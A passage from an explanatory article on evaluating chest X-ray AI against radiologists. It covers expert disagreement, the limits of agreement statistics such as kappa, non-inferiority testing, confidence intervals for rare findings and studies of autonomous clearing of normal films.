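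| | 5–0 | 162 | 4% | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Lung opacity | 3–2 | 106 | 52% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| | 4–1 | 125 | 54% | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| | 5–0 | 269 | 53% | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Pleural effusion | 3–2 | 83 | 42% | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| | 4–1 | 110 | 34% | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| | 5–0 | 307 | 10% | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

For support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, the radiologists scored 0.22 higher than Gemini 3 on the unanimous films and 0.03 lower on the most contested ones. For an enlarged heart, Gemini 3 scored half as high as the radiologists on the unanimous films, even though their overall F1 scores were nearly equal, at 0.66 for Gemini 3 and 0.68 for the radiologists.

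The radiologists' results were close to the model's predictions. Across the nine findings, they matched 63% of the 3–2 labels and 95% of the unanimous ones. The prediction for the unanimous films is less impressive, though, because the researchers set p to 0.97. Applied strictly, the model gives a p of 1, which would mean that every radiologist is right every time.

Contested films also distorted comparisons between AI models. Gemini 2.5 appeared better than Gemini 3 on contested films but worse on unanimous ones. Elangovan and colleagues recommend splitting results by level of agreement whenever experts themselves don't score highly, and reporting the number of films and the share of positives in each group.

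The researchers report the same pattern in about 200,000 mammogram readings, but this adds little to the comparison between humans and AI. The study had no independent doctor, so they picked the "human" answer at random from the answers of the doctors who had set the standard. When those doctors all agreed, the "human" answer had to match the standard.

### How well the argument holds up

The radiologists and all three AI models in the table scored about the same on films where support devices were contested, which supports the claim that those films can't be used to rank them. A program that answered "yes" to every film would score about the same too, with an F1 of 0.73.

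The large gap on the unanimous films is harder to interpret. Gemini 3's F1 and accuracy (72%) imply that it found nearly all the devices but also reported devices on about half of the films where five radiologists saw none. The prompt asked whether the patient had support devices but did not define them. If Gemini 3 counted monitoring leads or surgical clips and the radiologists did not, part of the gap comes from different definitions. Repeating the test with the radiologists' definition in the prompt would show how large that part is.

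The result for an enlarged heart rests on only six positives among the 162 unanimous films. Gemini 3's scores correspond to finding four of the six and raising 13 false alarms on the other 156 films. Even if it had found all six, its F1 would have been only 0.48 with that many false alarms. Its F1 fell from 0.67 on the contested films to 0.35 on the unanimous ones, mainly because positives were so much rarer, even though its accuracy rose from 63% to 91%.

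Accuracy is therefore the fairer measure for comparing the groups, and it shows the same pattern more weakly. Averaged over the nine findings, the radiologists led Gemini 3 by 10 percentage points on the unanimous films and by 3 on the 3–2 films. More than half of the lead on unanimous films came from support devices and enlarged cardiomediastinum, and the loose definition of the latter had already caused problems in report labels. For pleural effusion and atelectasis, the radiologists' lead was smaller on the unanimous films than on the 3–2 films (9 points versus 11 for effusion, and 3 versus 7 for atelectasis).

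Elangovan and colleagues also go too far in arguing that any classifier's expected accuracy falls to 60% on films with a p of 0.6. If 60% of all radiologists would call a film positive, a panel of five would call it positive by majority vote 68% of the time. One more radiologist would match the panel 54% of the time, but a system that always gave the more popular answer would match it 68% of the time. An AI trained on many radiologists' readings could do something like this. It might then score higher than individual radiologists on contested films by predicting the vote, without being any better at detecting disease.

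Films that radiologists label unanimously are also the easy ones. A system that fails on them is probably weak, provided it and the radiologists interpreted the question the same way, but success shows only that it can handle easy films. A second opinion could help patients most on the films that radiologists disagree about. These films are uninformative only because radiologists' votes determine the labels, and they could become the most useful part of the test if CT scans determined the labels instead.

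### Newer models

Newer models have replaced all those in the study. Gemini 3.1, the most recent of them, was not clearly better than Gemini 3. On cases with unanimous labels, it did better on support devices but missed all six enlarged hearts.

*CheXpercept* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on chest X-ray questions that come in stages. Depending on the type of case, GPT-5.4 answered 83–85% of first-stage questions correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro 81–95%. On the type with the most stages, where an early error carries forward, GPT-5.4 answered the last stage correctly in only 1.3% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 3.2%. With the effect of earlier errors removed, both models answered about 30% correctly at that stage.

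Two other comparisons cover difficult cases from across radiology. CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) reports scores of 51% for Gemini 3, 45% for trainees and 83% for qualified radiologists. A revised version of the exam also takes into account how confident each answer is. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident* reports that radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 on this version, while the best of the 16 models tested, which included Claude Fable, scored 758.

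Radiologists still scored highest on both versions of the exam, but the results don't separate cases on which experts agree from those on which they disagree, so they can't show whether newer models now match radiologists on ordinary X-rays with a clear answer.

### Keeping the spread of opinion

Splitting the films into groups still gives a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote equally firm labels. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, propose carrying the doubt through to the score. Their method has three steps:

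1. Use the readers' answers to estimate how plausible each possible label is, as a range of values instead of a single one.
2. Draw many sets of plausibilities from that range and note which label comes out on top each time.
3. Give the AI credit for a case according to how often its answer is the top label, then average over all cases.

In the simplest version for a yes-or-no finding, which starts with no leaning toward either answer, a 3–2 vote for pneumothorax makes "present" the top label in 66% of draws. An AI that answers "present" gets 0.66 of a point, and one that answers "absent" gets 0.34. "Present" is the top label in 89% of draws after a 4–1 vote and 98% after a 5–0 vote. If the CheXpert votes on heart size were scored this way, a system that matched every majority label would get about 85% instead of 100%.

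The tester also has to decide how much to trust the readers. Counting each vote twice would raise the 66% to 73%, and trusting the readers completely would raise it to 100%, which is the same as taking an ordinary majority vote. Stutz and colleagues report results for a range of trust levels because they don't claim to know the right one.

The researchers tried the method on photographs of skin conditions, with 419 possible diagnoses and ranked lists from several dermatologists for each case. The top diagnosis was seriously uncertain for at least a quarter of the cases. At one medium level of trust, a classifier's accuracy varied by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favourable draws. The ranking of the classifiers also changed when the researchers asked for the two or three most plausible diagnoses instead of one. A lead of one or two percentage points on such a dataset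 could therefore come from how the testers combined the dermatologists' opinions.

*Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) uses the same kind of plausibilities for systems that output a set of possible answers. Conformal prediction adjusts the size of the sets so that they contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. If the adjustment relies on majority labels, the sets may leave out diagnoses that a substantial minority of experts favoured.

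These methods measure disagreement, so they can't detect a mistake that every reader makes. If all five radiologists overlook a nodule, the method of Stutz and colleagues treats its absence as 98% certain. The researchers also acknowledge that their method can't easily distinguish disagreement caused by an ambiguous image from disagreement caused by careless reading.

Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, estimates how often an AI would agree with a new qualified reader, without assuming a true label. The study used five pathologists' readings of 1,144 spots on breast cancer slides, made with and without suggestions from another algorithm. The AI agreed with the pathologists about 55% of the time in both conditions. The level of agreement varied much more with the study's assumptions, including how far the AI and the readers tend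 to err together, than the difference between conditions did. The estimate without suggestions ranged from 42% to 65%, while the difference mostly stayed close to zero. Neither figure measures how often the AI or the pathologists were right.

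## What agreement statistics measure and what they hide

Many chest X-ray studies, like Olayinka's pathology study, measure only agreement, often because they have no better standard. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* calls agreement between two raters reliability and agreement with a gold standard validity. The common measures of reliability differ mainly in how much credit they give two readers for agreeing that a finding is absent.

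### Seven statistics from one table

In an invented example, two radiologists look for lung nodules on the same 1,000 films.

| | B reports a nodule | B reports none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reports a nodule | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| A reports none | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

They give the same answer on 950 films, so percent agreement is 95%. Most of that would happen even if their answers were unrelated. A reports a nodule on 5% of films and B on 6%, so by chance both would report one on 0.3% of films (0.05 × 0.06) and neither would on 89.3% (0.95 × 0.94), which makes 89.6% in all. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining gap the readers close:

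kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.950 − 0.896) / (1 − 0.896) = 0.52

Weighted kappa is for graded answers, such as absent, possible and present. It gives partial credit for near misses, for example half a point if one reader chooses "possible" and the other "present". With only two answers to choose from, there are no near misses, so weighted kappa is also 0.52.

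Fleiss' kappa works for more than two readers. It averages the agreement over all pairs of readers and calculates chance agreement from the pooled share of positive answers. That share is 5.5% here, and kappa is again 0.52.

The prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) assumes that chance agreement is always 50%, which makes it percent agreement on a different scale. When observed agreement is 95%, PABAK is 2 × 0.95 − 1 = 0.90.

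Positive agreement is the share of "yes" answers that the other reader matched. The two radiologists gave 110 "yes" answers in total, and 60 of them matched, so positive agreement is 0.55. Negative agreement is the same measure for "no" answers. Of the 1,890 "no" answers, 1,840 matched, so negative agreement is 0.97.

### Why kappa falls when a finding is rare

Suppose the radiologists still disagree on 50 films, but the number of films on which both see a nodule changes.

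| Both report a nodule | Neither does | Percent agreement | PABAK | Kappa | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 470 | 480 | 95% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 30 | 920 | 95% | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 945 | 95% | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect with real data. Two vets examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and agreed on whether the dog was fit to breed in 88% of cases, but kappa was only 0.18 because they rated very few dogs unfit. When the researchers altered the data to make the two ratings about equally common but kept the number of disagreements the same, kappa rose to 0.77.

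Statisticians often call kappa's dependence on prevalence a paradox, and it makes kappas hard to compare between hospitals or between findings. Biswas (2016), in *Method Comparison Study for Diagnostic Devices with Dichotomous Output*, calculates that the same test, with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, has a kappa of 0.40 against a perfect standard when 10% of patients have the condition and 0.70 when half do.

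But a low kappa for a rare finding often reflects real disagreement. In the last row of the table, the radiologists report a nodule on 55 films between them and agree on only five of those. The 95% agreement comes almost entirely from films on which neither reported a nodule.

### Six clinicians and 100 films

In a Danish study, the choice of statistic largely determined the conclusion. For *Clinicians’ Agreement on Extrapulmonary Radiographic Findings in Chest X-Rays* (2025), Pehrson, Li and colleagues had six clinicians label 100 films for findings outside the lungs, such as fractures, enlarged hearts and medical devices. Average PABAK (prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa) was 0.86 for the two novices, 0.90 for the two clinicians with intermediate experience and 0.91 for the two most experienced. On a widely used scale, anything above 0.80 counts as "almost perfect" agreement, and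 the researchers concluded that clinicians label these findings consistently whatever their experience.

Average negative agreement among the six was 0.97, but average positive agreement was only 0.25. A reader could conclude from the 0.25 that clinicians rarely agree on which films show these findings.

The label for abnormal lymph nodes is an extreme case. It scored 0.92 on Randolph's kappa, which extends PABAK to several readers, but its positive agreement was zero. The published figures imply that the clinicians marked 12 films in total and that no two marked the same one. The two most experienced readers made ten of those marks. Air under the skin had almost the same Randolph's kappa, 0.91, but a positive agreement of 0.81.

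The average positive agreement of 0.25 slightly understates how much the clinicians agreed. Eight labels had a positive agreement of zero, and some of these were catch-all categories, such as "other", that the clinicians hardly used. Without those eight, the average would be about 0.39. The researchers also chose the films mainly for their lung findings, so there were few positives to agree on. Still, when the clinicians labelled the films again at least three weeks later, their positive agreement with their own earlier labels averaged only 0.38.

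Pehrson and colleagues suggest that less experienced clinicians might be good enough to label films for AI. Positive labels matter most for that purpose, because a network can't learn to detect fractures without films labeled as showing them. PABAK is therefore the wrong statistic to rely on.

### Two systems with the same kappa

In another invented example, 50 of 1,000 films show a suspicious nodule, and the reference standard is correct. System A misses 25 of the nodules and raises no false alarms. System B finds all 50 but raises 48 false alarms.

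| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed nodules | 25 | 0 |
| False alarms | 0 | 48 |
| Percent agreement | 97.5% | 95.2% |
| PABAK | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Positive agreement | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 100% |
| Specificity | 100% | 94.9% |

Kappa is practically the same for both systems, and both values count as "substantial" on the scale that Pehrson and colleagues used. Percent agreement and PABAK are higher for the system that misses half the nodules. Positive agreement, like kappa, doesn't distinguish the two systems. Neither does F1, which is the same calculation when one of the "readers" is the reference standard.

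The two systems have equal kappas here, so 25 missed nodules lower kappa as much as 48 false alarms, or about two false alarms per miss. Percent agreement counts one miss the same as one false alarm. Neither weighting is based on a judgement about patients. If system A cleared normal films on its own, 25 people with a suspicious nodule would go home without follow-up. With system B, 48 people might have a CT scan they didn't need. Most doctors would probably accept more than two unnecessary scans to avoid one such miss.

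The statistics also leave out how serious each error is. System A's 25 misses could be faint 5-millimetre spots or obvious 25-millimetre nodules, and every number in the table would be the same. Weighted kappa doesn't solve this, because its usual weights depend on how far apart two grades are, not on the harm to the patient, so grading a finding too low counts the same as grading it too high by the same amount.

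FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) discourages using overall agreement or kappa alone to describe a test. It recommends publishing the full two-by-two table along with positive percent agreement and negative percent agreement. These are calculated like sensitivity and specificity, but FDA reserves those terms for comparisons with a reference standard. Positive percent agreement is easily confused with positive agreement, which is a different statistic. For system A, positive percent agreement is 50% and positive agreement is 0.67.

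### What "as good as a radiologist" can mean

The weakest version of this claim is that the AI agrees with radiologists as well as they agree with each other. Testing it requires several radiologists to read the same films independently. *Navigating the Spectrum* (Kromrey, Steiner and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which the kappa between an AI and the best of three radiologists was 0.49 for nodules, 0.74 for pneumonia and 0.92 for pleural effusion, while the average kappa among the three radiologists was 0.40. However, this compares the AI's agreement with one selected reader to an average over all three.

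Comparing the AI with a consensus can also make it look better than it is. *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (2025), a paper on detecting seizures in newborns, describes tests that compare the AI's agreement with the majority vote to the agreement among individual experts. A majority vote contains fewer random errors than one person's answers, so it is easier to match. Suppose three radiologists are each right on 90% of films and make their errors independently. Any two of them agree on 82% of films. Their majority vote is right on 97%, and an AI that is right on only 84% would agree with that vote on 82%. The AI would seem as good as the radiologists even though it makes 60% more errors than each of them.

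A fairer test replaces each human reader with the AI in turn and checks whether agreement within the group falls. In the original version of this test, the AI passes if the 95% confidence interval for the change in agreement includes zero for at least one replacement. A small test set widens the interval, which makes the test easier to pass.

A stronger claim is that the AI's accuracy is non-inferior to a radiologist panel's. To test this, researchers need a reference standard independent of both the AI and the panel, and they must set a margin in advance, which is the largest shortfall they would accept. Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points of sensitivity and the AI scores 2 points lower than the panel. If the confidence interval runs from 4 points lower to no difference, the AI passes. If it runs from 7 points lower to 3 points higher, the AI fails because the true shortfall could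 be more than 5 points.

Without an equivalence margin, finding no significant difference is weak evidence of equality, because small studies often miss real differences. Olayinka had no agreed margin for the pathology comparison and so did not treat a near-zero difference as proof of equivalence.

Even with a margin, the word "non-inferior" can mislead. *An International Non-Inferiority Study for the Benchmarking of AI* compared eight commercial AI models with 204 radiologists on mammograms and chest X-rays, including a type of chest X-ray used for mass screening. Two experienced radiologists set the labels, using laboratory tests and follow-up where applicable. Overall, the AI had an AUC of 0.87 and a sensitivity of 71%, compared with 0.96 and 91% for the radiologists. The researchers concluded both that the radiologists were more accurate on chest X-rays and that the AI was non-inferior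 to them. Both can be true if the margin is wide enough, so a hospital should check the margin before relying on the result.

An AI with non-inferior accuracy can still miss different patients than radiologists do. Barnhart and Haber explain that two methods are interchangeable only if their results for the same person are as similar as repeated results from one method. To test whether an AI is interchangeable with radiologists, researchers measure how often two radiologists agree, replace one of them with the AI, and measure agreement again. *MRI of non-specific low back pain and/or lumbar radiculopathy* uses this approach to compare two scanning protocols and calls the difference in agreement the individual equivalence index.

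The test needs at least two radiologists per film and a margin for how far agreement may fall, but no reference standard. *SIFTING* (2026) applied a version of it to software that extracts the stage of lung tumours from reports. The researchers replaced a randomly chosen human reader with the software, repeated this on 5,000 resampled sets of reports, and allowed agreement to fall by no more than 0.5%.

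Interchangeability does not measure whether the radiologists are right, so an AI that finds nodules they miss could fail because it disagrees with them. A useless system can also pass if the finding is rare and the tester uses percent agreement. Suppose 50 of 1,000 films show a nodule, and each radiologist, independently of the other radiologists, detects 70% of the nodules and wrongly reports one on 2% of the other films. Two radiologists would agree on 94.2% of films. A program that always answered "no nodule" would agree with each of them on 94.6% of films.

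### A commercial system and 1,506 patients

Kromrey and colleagues ran Infervision's InferRead DR Chest on films from 1,506 patients at a German university hospital and compared its answers on four findings with the radiologists' reports. When the two differed, a pair of chest specialists reviewed the film with the AI's answer in front of them and revised the report if they thought it was wrong. The researchers used these revised reports for the comparison. The AI and the radiologists differed on at least one finding in 43% of patients.

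The counts in this table follow from the published totals.

| Finding | Both report it | Only the AI does | Only the radiologists do | Neither does | Kappa | PABAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 167 | 6 | 143 | 1,190 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Pneumonia | 166 | 256 | 13 | 1,071 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Nodule | 76 | 173 | 8 | 1,249 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Fracture | 83 | 189 | 15 | 1,219 | 0.39 | 0.73 |

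A hospital can't judge from kappa alone which findings the software is likely to miss. Pleural effusion had the highest kappa, but it was also the finding the software missed most often. The software missed 143 of the 310 effusions that the radiologists reported (46%). It missed only 8 of 84 nodules, but kappa for nodules was much lower, mainly because the software also reported 173 that the radiologists rejected.

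Kromrey and colleagues explain many of the disagreements. The radiologists saw some of the missed effusions on the side view, which the software didn't use. The software also mistook nipple shadows and oxygen tubing for nodules, dense breast tissue for pneumonia, and the surfaces of the shoulder joint for fractures. The radiologists were probably right in most of these cases. But the researchers also show a rib fracture and a nodule that the software found and the radiologists missed.

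The study doesn't show how often the AI and the original reports were right, because the specialists had no CT scans and knew the AI's answer, which may have influenced them. They also reviewed only the disagreements. For a yes-or-no finding, revising disputed answers can only increase agreement, so the kappas are at least as high as they would have been with the original reports. The FDA points out that even settling disagreements by coin toss would raise apparent agreement.

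An FDA example shows how much this can distort accuracy. A new test and an older one agree on 211 of 220 patients. A reference standard shows that the new test was right in eight of the nine disagreements. If the tester corrects only those nine results and assumes that both tests were right about the other 211 patients, the new test appears to detect 45 of 46 patients with the condition, or 98%. In fact, it detects 44 of 51, or 86%, because both tests missed the same six patients.

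### 5,289 disagreements in two Dutch hospitals

*Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* used disagreement to look for radiologists' mistakes. Software from Oxipit compared 25,104 films from a general hospital and a cancer centre with their finished reports. One program read the film and another read the report. The system flagged a case if the film appeared to show something potentially important, such as a nodule or a pneumothorax, that the report didn't mention.

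It flagged 5,289 cases, or 21%. A radiologist employed by Oxipit reviewed them and judged that 47 contained a clinically relevant finding that the reporting radiologist had missed. The hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35 of the 47, including 25 nodules, six pneumothoraces and four consolidations. They rejected seven because the finding was not clearly there, three because it was already known and unchanged, and two because it was not relevant to the patient's care.

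The reporting radiologist therefore made an error that mattered in under 1% of the flagged cases. The AI didn't necessarily misread the film in the rest. About 18% of a random sample of flagged reports used general phrases such as "known extensive disease", which the software didn't match to the individual findings on the film. In other cases, the AI was right about a finding that didn't matter. The study doesn't give separate totals for these cases and the AI's errors.

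The count of 35 may also be too low. Oxipit's reviewer averaged about three seconds per case and had no earlier films to compare. Nobody at the hospitals checked the 5,242 cases the reviewer dismissed. The study also had no data on what happened to the patients, so "relevant" was a radiologist's judgement.

If a radiologist reported a nodule and the AI detected none, the system didn't flag the case for the reviewer, so the study can't show how many findings the AI missed. The system also couldn't catch cases where a radiologist described a cancerous nodule but called it harmless, because the report did mention the nodule.

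*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested an AI on fractures in children with brittle bones. In 86 cases, at least five of seven radiologists contradicted the AI. The reference standard supported the radiologists in 76 of these cases (52 fractures the AI missed and 24 false alarms) and the AI in the other ten. This suggests that an AI is usually wrong when it contradicts most of a group of radiologists, but a single radiologist is a weaker check than five.

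### Agreement as a cheap first screen

Despite these problems, agreement is a sensible place to start because it costs little to measure. A hospital already has thousands of films with reports, so it can run a new system on them before paying for panels of radiologists or collecting CT results. If the system misses half the effusions in the reports, as InferRead did, the hospital can investigate before using it in patient care. It can also repeat the comparison after a software update to see whether the pattern of disagreement has changed.

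Disagreements also show where expert time is best spent. In the Dutch study, the first review took less than five hours, or under nine minutes per miss that the hospitals later confirmed. Rereading all 25,104 films at one minute each would have taken about 420 hours.

For this to work, the hospital has to count the two kinds of disagreement separately for each finding. Poor agreement alone doesn't show whether the AI or the radiologist is wrong. Biswas adds that high agreement is meaningful only if the comparator is already known to perform acceptably.

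The hospital also needs to check some of the cases on which the AI and the report agree, preferably against CT or later diagnoses, because comparing the two can't reveal findings that both missed. In the Dutch study, 19,815 films were not flagged. If one in 1,000 of them contained a missed relevant finding, about 20 patients would be affected, but a random check of 500 films would more likely than not include none of these cases.

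## Test size and the rate of rare misses

Even with perfect labels, a test includes only some of the patients a system will be used on, and different patients would give a somewhat different score. A confidence interval shows how large that effect could be. Testers usually report a 95% interval, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated tests. The width of the interval for sensitivity depends on how many films show the finding, not on the total number of films in the test.

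Suppose a system detects 45 of 50 pneumothoraces. Its measured sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 96% by Wilson's method. If it detects 450 of 500, the sensitivity is still 90%, but the interval narrows to 87% to 92%. Adding 10,000 films without a pneumothorax would make the estimate of specificity more precise but would not change either interval.

A large set of films can therefore still be a small test of how often software misses abnormal ones. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* evaluated software for recognising normal films on a set of 522, of which only 64 were abnormal. The software detected 62 of the 64, or 97%, with a confidence interval of 89% to 99%.

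### How to calculate the interval

The simplest formula, with p as the measured sensitivity and n as the number of positive films, is

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n).

Because n is under a square root, halving the width of the range takes four times as many positive films. The formula is also unreliable for results near 100%. *Deep-COVID* (2020), an early attempt to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays, used it on about 3,000 negative films and 100 positive ones, and reported margins of about 1 percentage point for specificity and 2.7 points for sensitivity. With 100 films, a margin of 2.7 points corresponds to a sensitivity of 98%, so the range would extend to an impossible 100.7%. Wilson's method gives a range of 93% to 99%.

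Many researchers use the bootstrap instead. They draw a new set of the same size at random from the test films, allowing the same film to come up more than once, and recalculate the score. They repeat this thousands of times and report the range that covers the middle 95% of the results. This works well when the test set has many positive films. But if a system detects all seven pneumothoraces in a test, every resampled set also gives 100%, so the interval has no width, whereas Wilson's method gives 65% to 100%.

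André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, warn that such single-point intervals hide the uncertainty. They tested several methods of calculating intervals on 24 medical imaging tasks, with 19 trained models for each type of task. A reliable interval needed between a few dozen and several thousand cases, depending on the task, the accuracy measure and the method.

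### Rare findings in public test sets

Carefully labelled public chest X-ray test sets often contain only a few positive cases of a rare finding. *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten published models on 12 datasets. Its CheXpert test set had 403 films, about seven with a pneumothorax (1.7%) and five with a fracture (1.2%). With seven positive cases, each missed pneumothorax lowers sensitivity by 14 percentage points, and a system that detects six of them has a 95% confidence interval for sensitivity of 49% to 97%.

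The AUC has the same problem, even though it uses every film. With seven positives and 396 negatives, a standard formula puts the margin of error for an AUC of 0.90 at about 0.15 either way.

*A generalized deep learning model for multi-disease Chest X-Ray diagnostics* (2020) tested its model on CheXpert's smaller validation set, which gave it eight cases of pneumonia. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) used 202 frontal films from the same set to study how far a model's confidence can be trusted for pneumothorax and pleural effusion. Wei and colleagues report that the 200-film REVEAL-CXR benchmark has fewer than ten cases each of enlarged lymph nodes and hiatal hernia (part of the stomach pushing up into the chest).

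The CheXpert competition partly avoided the problem by ranking models on only five findings. According to *Interpreting chest X-rays via CNNs that exploit hierarchical disease dependencies* (2019), the organisers chose these five for their clinical importance and their prevalence in the validation set. Pneumothorax and fracture are not among them, so a model's rank doesn't measure how well it detects either.

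Far larger test sets exist, but they usually have weaker labels. Xu and colleagues used 161,175 films from one Chinese hospital, of which 4.1% (about 6,600) showed a pneumothorax. That many positive films is enough to measure a sensitivity of 95% to within about half a percentage point. But the labels came from routine reports, and errors in them could put the true sensitivity well outside that range.

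Testers can also collect known positive cases until they have enough. This keeps the test to a manageable size, but people who pick cases by hand tend to pick the obvious ones. *Development and Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Detection of Critical Findings* (2018), a study of software for head CT scans, points out this problem. The researchers calculated that they needed about 80 positive scans to measure a sensitivity of 70% to within ten percentage points. For a finding present in 1% of scans, they needed about 20,000 randomly chosen scans to measure the AUC to within 0.05, and they collected more than that.

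### Four radiologists are also a small sample

A claim that AI outperforms radiologists depends on which radiologists took part. *CheXNet* (2017), the Stanford pneumonia study, compared its network with four radiologists on 420 films. The network's F1 score was 0.435, and the radiologists' average was 0.387. The confidence interval for the difference, 0.005 to 0.084, excluded zero, so the researchers called the network significantly better.

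The researchers calculated that interval by resampling the films 10,000 times while keeping the same four radiologists. It therefore covers how the result might change with other films, but not with other radiologists. The four had between 4 and 28 years of experience, and only one had specialist training in chest imaging. The radiologists also supplied the labels, since the researchers scored each reader against the others' answers. Replacing one radiologist would have changed both the network's score and the radiologists' average score it was compared with.

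An invented example shows how much the number of radiologists can matter. Suppose four radiologists have sensitivities of 66%, 74%, 78% and 86%, each measured on enough films to be almost exact. Their average is 76%, but if they are a random sample of the profession, the 95% interval for the average radiologist runs from 63% to 89%. An AI with a sensitivity of 84% beats three of the four and leads their average by eight points, yet it may be no better than the average radiologist. With 16 radiologists who had the same average and spread, the interval would be 72% to 80%, and the AI's lead would be convincing.

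### Picking the best model or threshold

Testing many models on one small set and reporting the best one inflates that model's score. Suppose 20 models all have a true sensitivity of 85%, and a researcher tests them on the same 50 positive films. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 94% on average, by luck. With 500 positive films, it would score about 88%. Real models tend to miss the same films, so their scores vary less and the best score is inflated less, but it is still too high on average.

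Leaderboards make this kind of selection routine. *CheXbreak* (2021) used ten models from the top of the CheXpert leaderboard, whose official test set has 500 studies. All ten were ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks. A developer who tries many combinations of networks and keeps the one that scores best on a small set makes the same selection in private.

Choosing the threshold on the test films has a similar effect. Suppose a tester lowers the threshold until the system detects all n positive films in the test. The next positive patient from the same population is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores, and the system misses that patient if their score is the lowest. The chance of a miss is therefore 1 / (n + 1) on average. With 20 positive films, a measured sensitivity of 100% would fall to about 95% in new patients.

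Xu and colleagues compared models by their specificity at 95% sensitivity, with the threshold set on the test films themselves. With seven pneumothoraces, detecting six gives only 86% sensitivity, so reaching 95% means detecting all seven. The specificity then depends on the pneumothorax the model scored lowest, and the same threshold would miss about one in eight new pneumothoraces. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may need recalibration before clinical use.

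The usual protection against an inflated score is to choose the model and threshold on one set of films, then test once on another. The RSNA withholds half of REVEAL-CXR, 100 films, and runs the models on them itself, so developers can't tune their models to those films. But if the RSNA tests dozens of models, the best score will still be partly due to luck.

### Claims of superiority without intervals

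Medical imaging researchers often leave out the calculations needed to judge whether one model really outperforms another. In *Confidence intervals uncovered*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2024) examined all 221 papers on segmentation (outlining organs or abnormalities) from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference on medical image computing. More than half did not assess how much performance varied, and only one gave confidence intervals. According to André and colleagues, the FDA requires companies to report these intervals when they apply to sell AI devices, so the omissions are a bigger problem in research papers than in regulatory files.

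A follow-up study, *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025), added 126 classification papers from the same conference and estimated how many claims of progress could be due to chance. Over 80% of the papers claimed their new method outperformed earlier ones, but only 13% of the classification papers ran a significance test. The median lead in accuracy was 0.01, and the median test set had 500 images.

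A lead of 0.01 in accuracy on 500 images is five images. Suppose model A is right and model B wrong on 30 images, B is right and A wrong on 25, and they are both right or both wrong on the rest. With no prior reason to favour either model, there is still about a 25% chance that A is no better than B. With 4,000 images and the same proportions (240 against 200), that chance drops to about 3%.

Christodoulou and colleagues calculated, for each paper, the chance that the method claimed to be best was not really better. That chance exceeded 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 30% in 58% of them. They estimate that showing a lead of 0.01 requires a test set at least eight times the median size, or about 4,000 images.

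Many of the new methods may be slightly better even though the tests were too small to show it, so the 86% is not the share of claims that are false. The researchers lacked the papers' raw results, so they estimated from other data how often two models are right on the same image. Their conclusion held when they varied that estimate. The papers cover all of medical imaging, so the figures may differ for chest X-rays, but a one-point lead on a few hundred images is weak evidence in any type of imaging.

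### The rule of three

Sometimes a test finds no misses at all. If the true miss rate is r, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3/n.

By the rule of three, the true miss rate could still be as high as 1% after 300 cases without a miss. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases with no misses, 4,700 with one, or 6,300 with two.

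Only films that show the finding can be used to measure how often a system misses it. To show that a system misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 pneumothoraces, testers need 3,000 films with a pneumothorax. At the 1.7% prevalence in the CheXpert test set, they would need about 175,000 consecutive films to get that many.

A good system can also fail such a test. If its true miss rate is 1 in 2,000, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a miss. A developer who wants a fair chance of proving that the miss rate is below the limit needs a much larger study.

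### Clearing normal films in Danish hospitals

Rare misses matter most when AI reports normal films without a radiologist. A miss here is an abnormal film that the software classifies as normal.

*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) tested a commercial tool on films from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Two chest radiologists set the reference standard and a third settled disagreements, all without seeing the AI's results. They judged 429 films normal and 1,100 abnormal, including 617 with critical abnormalities.

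| | AI clears the film | AI does not clear it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 10 | 1,090 | 1,100 |
| Normal | 120 | 309 | 429 |
| Total | 130 | 1,399 | 1,529 |

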